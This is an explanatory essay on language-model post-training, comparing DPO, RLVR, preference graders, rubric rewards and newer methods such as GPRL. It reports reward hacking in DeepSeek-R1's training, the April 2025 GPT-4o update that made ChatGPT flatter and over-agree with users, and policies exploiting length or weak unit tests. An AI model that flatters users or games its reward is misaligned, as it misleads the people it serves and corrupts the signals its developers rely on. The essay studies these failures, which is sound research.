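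However, a developer can use both, and in the Olmo ablation the model with both stages was better than the one with RLVR alone. Whether that advantage would last through a much longer RLVR run is unknown. On AIME 2025, the model without DPO had already nearly caught up. Lambert himself said on the Interconnects podcast that he wasn't sure a recipe built around reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, would help models as small as Olmo. His conclusion is therefore better supported for DPO as the main method than for DPO as a short stage before RLVR.

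### How much of this did preference theory predict?

Preference theory did predict that DPO can go beyond its data. Song and colleagues constructed a case where this happens to show that likelihood displacement can be useful. The model in the headings experiment extrapolated in the same way, and its 81 headings are also an example of the overoptimization that Huang and colleagues warned about.

The theory also gives a reason to stop early. Olmo's labels always favored the larger Qwen model, so they resemble the unanimous labels for which the DPO loss has no finite optimum. Ettinger and colleagues cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues on this point, and they tuned the amount of data and the learning rate to limit how far DPO could move the model.

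The theory was less helpful for choosing pairs. One-sided comparisons give little information about the size of a difference, so closer pairs are better for learning accurate Bradley–Terry scores, but the Olmo team deliberately made its pairs more one-sided. This choice may be compatible with the theory if DPO mainly needs a reliable direction of improvement and can do without accurate scores. The coverage guarantees don't apply directly either, because they assume that the reference policy wrote the responses, and two Qwen models wrote Olmo's.

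Most of the theorems also evaluate the policy at the end of preference training, so they don't predict which policy will gain most from RLVR or explain why a weaker SFT model can be the better start for DPO. Coverage is a possible explanation for the latter. An SFT model with a higher average score can still give very low probability to the kinds of responses in the preference pairs, which would limit how much DPO can improve it. A developer could test this by measuring, before DPO begins, how likely each SFT model is to write the preferred responses.

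## Where do preferences still enter the reward?

Preferences now enter mainly through the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers train reward models and graders on comparisons, have graders compare rollouts during training, and write rubrics that describe a good response. On a slide in his Cornell talk, Lambert says modern training environments rely heavily on graders in domains without a verifier. Fewer of these preferences may come directly from people. On Interconnects, Lambert guessed that developers still use some human preference data but that synthetic data now has a much bigger role.

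### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

The final reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues added general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They kept this phase short because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

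The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. The safety reward model learned from single responses labeled safe or unsafe, so it needed no comparisons.

During this stage, R1's scores rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges answers to ordinary requests. Its scores in mathematics and coding changed little. The new general requests may account for part of the gain, but 400 steps is a short time for such a large change.

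### A preference grader inside an RLVR stage

NVIDIA used preferences more widely in Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an RLVR stage with 21 training environments, followed by a software engineering stage and then an RLHF stage. A grader trained on human comparisons supplied rewards in the RLHF stage and throughout the RLVR stage. One RLVR dataset, which tests whether a model follows complex instructions, used a rubric. The RLHF stage also included a check of tool calls, according to NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)*. A stage's name therefore doesn't reliably show which rewards it used, and counting every rollout in NVIDIA's RLVR stage as verifiable would overstate the share of rewards that came from verifiers.

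The grader is a reasoning model about twice the size of the policy. NVIDIA started from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and trained it on three sources of human preferences, including votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The grader compares rollouts in pairs and follows principles that NVIDIA wrote to guide the policy's behavior on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. The reward thus combines the voters' preferences with NVIDIA's.

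*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a smaller model, describes how the company trained an earlier grader by reinforcement learning on similar data. According to evidence it cites, graders that write out their judgments generalize better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are therefore harder to exploit. In a common form of this training, the grader receives a reward of 1 for choosing the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. People's preferences serve as the reference answers, and the grader learns from them much as a policy learns from a verifier.

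NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to the open version of the recipe, lists a KL penalty of zero for the RLVR and software stages and 0.0001 for the RLHF stage. NVIDIA calls this penalty critical for keeping the abilities learned earlier, but by the formula for the optimal policy it is extremely weak. If one response's reward were just 0.001 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what it is under the reference policy. The penalty can slow the policy's drift during a short stage, but it would not keep the policy close to the reference policy if training reached the optimum.

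It is unclear how much the final RLHF stage improved the model. Timbers gave no numbers for the large gains he mentioned on Interconnects, and NVIDIA's main results table covers only the finished model. That model scored 73.9 on the second version of Arena-Hard, against 75.2 for a Qwen model of similar size and 90.3 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It still trailed both models in chat after RLHF, though it may have been much worse before.

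Preference training can also undo earlier progress. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that running RLHF on responses both with and without reasoning slightly improved some benchmarks but made the model much worse at following instructions. The model could not fully recover its gains from RLVR, so the team ran RLHF only on responses with reasoning. The same recipe uses a grader to compare every pair of rollouts for a prompt, which takes a lot of compute because a group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs. NVIDIA nevertheless used a preference grader again for Nemotron 3 Ultra and released the grader with the model.

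### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users noticed the effect of a new preference signal. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which can favor agreeable answers. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the results of standard evaluations and small user tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

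OpenAI did not disclose how heavily it weighted the ratings. It made other changes at the same time, including to memory and training data, and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that changes to the reward can visibly alter a model's manner within one update, but weaker evidence that the ratings alone did so.

A signal with a small weight can have a large effect when responses earn nearly the same main reward. If eight rollouts are equally accurate and one flatters the user, the low-weight signal alone determines which one training favors. The small length bonuses in GRPO can have the same effect.

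### From a rubric to a reward

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked. A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit by listing what a response should and should not contain. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight.
2. The policy generates a group of rollouts.
3. A grader reads each rollout and decides which criteria it meets.
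4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight.
5. GRPO or a similar method compares the resulting scores within the group.

Suppose the policy writes four letters of condolence to the colleague whose mother has died, and the weights add up to 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy for the death | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
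| Assumes nothing about the colleague's religion | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions something specific about the mother | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Offers practical help | 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Score** | | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |

The weights still reflect a preference even though nobody compared the letters with one another, because someone decided that a personal detail is worth twice as much as an offer of help. If those two weights were reversed, the second letter would have the highest score.

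In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best version achieved a relative improvement of up to about 30% over models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. Rubrics also helped smaller judge models agree with human preferences.

A November 2026 paper on tool use shows how a rubric can also encode prohibitions. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is normally the share $c$ of required criteria that a rollout meets, minus a term for prohibited content. If the model makes a forbidden change to its environment or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

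$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25.$$

Suppose a task has eight criteria. A model that meets six of them earns 0.75, but if it also sends an unrequested email, it earns about −0.06. A model that meets all eight and sends the email earns 0, less than the 0.125 for meeting one criterion without side effects. Even if each criterion is easy to check, ranking the outcomes this way is a judgment about how an assistant should behave.

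### Where rubrics fall short

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with turning rubrics into scores. Detailed criteria take a lot of work to write by hand, and those written by language models can be inconsistent. Each judgment also adds noise. If the grader overlooks the personal detail in the first letter, that letter's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and its advantage from +1.07 to +0.33, while the second letter's advantage rises to +1.00. Judging each criterion separately and taking a majority vote makes the scores more stable but uses much more computation.

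Simple rubrics also stop being useful as the policy improves. Once all four letters meet every criterion, they all score 1 and give GRPO no training signal, even if one is moving and another is mechanical. A pairwise grader could still choose between them. Writing new criteria during training helps, but the new criteria may drift from the original task or focus on quirks of the policy's latest responses.

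Xu and colleagues therefore use rubrics only to accept or reject a whole group of rollouts. For each prompt, the reference policy generates a few yes-or-no criteria that a good reference answer must satisfy. Training skips a group if too few rollouts satisfy any one criterion, or if the highest-scoring rollouts fail too many criteria. In the example, requiring at least two letters to mention something specific about the mother would reject the whole group.

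The reward itself comes from the reference answer. It is higher when a rollout's reasoning makes the words of that answer more likely, with more weight on words whose probability varies most between rollouts. Before adding the rubric gates, Xu and colleagues saw groups in which no response meaningfully revised a scientific paragraph. GRPO still gave these responses different advantages, and the model eventually collapsed. With the gates, their method beat the baselines on four datasets from science, medicine, law and finance, and reached comparable performance up to two or three times faster. The method needs a good reference answer for every prompt, which many open-ended requests lack.

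### Which theory fits a grader?

A rubric score rates a single response. If the grader always gives the same response the same score, the score can serve as $r(x,y)$ in the KL-penalized objective, and the formula for the optimal policy holds. The Bradley–Terry model isn't needed because there are no comparisons to model. The theory doesn't establish whether the rubric's criteria measure what people value.

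Training with a reward model or grader learned from people's comparisons fits the theory of RLHF better than that of DPO, because the policy generates fresh responses. Song and colleagues' local coverage result applies here if there is a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues' sample-size bounds are harder to apply because they assume a linear reward, whereas NVIDIA's grader generates written reasoning before its judgment.

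When a grader compares rollouts during training, the reward can also depend on the other responses. Suppose it compares every pair in a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout's reward is its average chance of being preferred:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$

This resembles the objective behind IPO, which rewards a response for its chance of beating one from a fixed policy $\mu$. Here the competing response comes from the current policy, which improves during training. A letter that wins 80% of its comparisons early in training might win only 30% later.

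For any pair of responses, the two chances of winning add up to 1, so the average reward in every group is one half. The policy can still learn from the advantages which responses are better, but the average reward would stay flat however much the responses improved. With a verifier, the average reward equals the success rate, and the formulas for that rate under RLVR depend on this equality. A developer who uses only comparisons within a group has to measure progress another way, for example by comparing new responses with those of an earlier model.

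### Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization

Two methods from 2026 bring preference models into online reinforcement learning, one to train the grader and the other to train the policy. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader that reasons before it scores, unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which outputs a score directly. But the dataset contains only people's choices, not the reasoning that should lead to them.

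Their grader reads one response at a time, writes down its thoughts, and then answers a question such as "Is this response good?" Its score for the response is the probability of "Yes". Since the grader could have reasoned differently, the method averages this probability over possible thoughts. If $p^+$ is the average for the response that people preferred and $p^-$ the average for the other, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

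$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p$ as the hidden score. To make the observed choices more likely, training follows the direction

$$\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\,\big(\nabla_\phi \log p^+ - \nabla_\phi \log p^-\big),$$

where $\phi$ are the grader's weights. The gradient has the same structure as DPO's, including the weight on each pair. If the averages are 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the other, the pair has a weight of 0.25. If they are the other way around, the weight is 0.75.

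In practice, the grader samples four thoughts for each response. Suppose the four thoughts for a preferred response lead to "Yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each thought's share of the credit is its probability divided by the total of 2.4, so the first gets 38% and the last 13%. Training makes the thoughts with more credit more likely. For a rejected response the sign reverses, so training discourages the thoughts that led the grader to approve of it.

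Feng and colleagues tested graders of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. They measured how often each grader agreed with the labels on new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
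| Ordinary Bradley–Terry, with thoughts written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| New method without the pair weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| New method | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Thoughts written in advance barely helped, so the grader benefited from learning how to reason about responses. Most of the method's accuracy in mathematics and on helpfulness depended on the pair weight, which comes directly from the Bradley–Terry model. Part of the mathematics of preference theory was therefore useful for training the grader, which is itself a reasoning model.

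Graders trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the standard Bradley–Terry model in these experiments. This seems to contradict NVIDIA's results, where the grader kept improving through reinforcement learning. Model size may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues note that the earlier methods depend on strong base models, and NVIDIA's grader has about 30 times as many parameters as their largest one. Their main experiments measure only the grader's accuracy, and a grader that agrees with people slightly more often could still have a flaw that a policy learns to exploit.

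### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) attributes this kind of exploitation to the use of a single score. Quality has several aspects, such as accuracy, safety and style. If one score combines them, the policy can raise that score through whichever aspect affects it most, often length, while the others get worse.

They replace the score with an existing preference model that represents each response as a point in several planes. In a single plane with all points at distance 1 from the center, the score of $y_i$ against $y_j$ is $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle of $y_i$. A positive score means that $y_i$ is better. If three responses are at 0°, 120° and 240°, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, which is a cycle that the Bradley–Terry model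 rules out.

With $k$ planes, the preference model adds up the scores, weighted by how much each plane matters for the prompt, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. General preference reinforcement learning (GPRL) keeps the planes separate for longer:

1. The policy generates eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, a response's score is its average score against the other seven.
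3. The method subtracts the group's mean from the scores in each plane and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It adds up the results, using the preference model's weights for the planes.
5. The total replaces the advantage in GRPO.

If scores vary ten times as much in a plane related to length as in the other planes, a simple sum would mostly reward length. The third step prevents this by making the scores vary equally in every plane. GPRL also monitors each plane's share of the original variation. When these shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of the plane whose share has grown and raises the KL penalty.

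Umer and colleagues prove that the method can reject a policy that improves one aspect at the expense of the rest. Their theorem assumes that the weighted losses in the other aspects exceed the weighted gain in the improved one. Because this assumption is just the conclusion rearranged, the case for the method rests on experiments.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the same prompts with different methods, and the same preference data was used for both kinds of reward model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

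| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 7.90 | 35.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 8.03 | 37.1 |
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model | 41.9% | 7.69 | 35.4 |
| GPRL | 56.5% | 8.33 | 38.0 |

GPRL's answers on AlpacaEval were also about 15% shorter than GRPO's. With only one plane, its win rate was 44.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra planes. Standardizing all planes together lowered the win rate by about four points and made the answers nearly a third longer. The drift control made little difference at first, but after five passes through the data the model scored 8.7 points higher with it than without.

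The comparison may exaggerate GPRL's advantage over GRPO. Umer and colleagues report results after three passes, when GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward model had already peaked and begun to decline. A developer could have stopped that run earlier, as DeepSeek did with R1. All the win rates come from a language model judge, and the experiments started from a single 8-billion-parameter model that was already old in 2026. GPRL also can't correct for an aspect of quality that its preference model doesn't represent, and dividing by the standard deviation can amplify that model's biases.

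### Do the sources of reward differ in kind?

Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, thinks RLHF and RLVR are mathematically more alike than the debate suggests. According to the show notes of Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, he describes both as policy gradient methods that differ in their input data. He also thinks people underappreciated GRPO's move toward rewards that developers can trust, since developers can check a math answer but not a human preference.

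Published recipes support his claim about the algorithm. DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and NVIDIA used it with both verifiers and a preference grader in a single stage. Developers are also more cautious with preference-based rewards, which are less trustworthy. DeepSeek limited them to 400 steps, and NVIDIA added a KL penalty only at the RLHF stage.

However, a reward model that is accurate on the responses people compared may become less accurate as the policy moves away from them. A verifier that compares numbers does not lose accuracy in this way, although the policy can learn to exploit gaps in a weak set of unit tests. Coverage matters more for a learned reward because it affects both whether the reward is right and whether the policy can find good responses. In this respect, learned and verifiable rewards need different theories, even when both are used with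 the same GRPO update.
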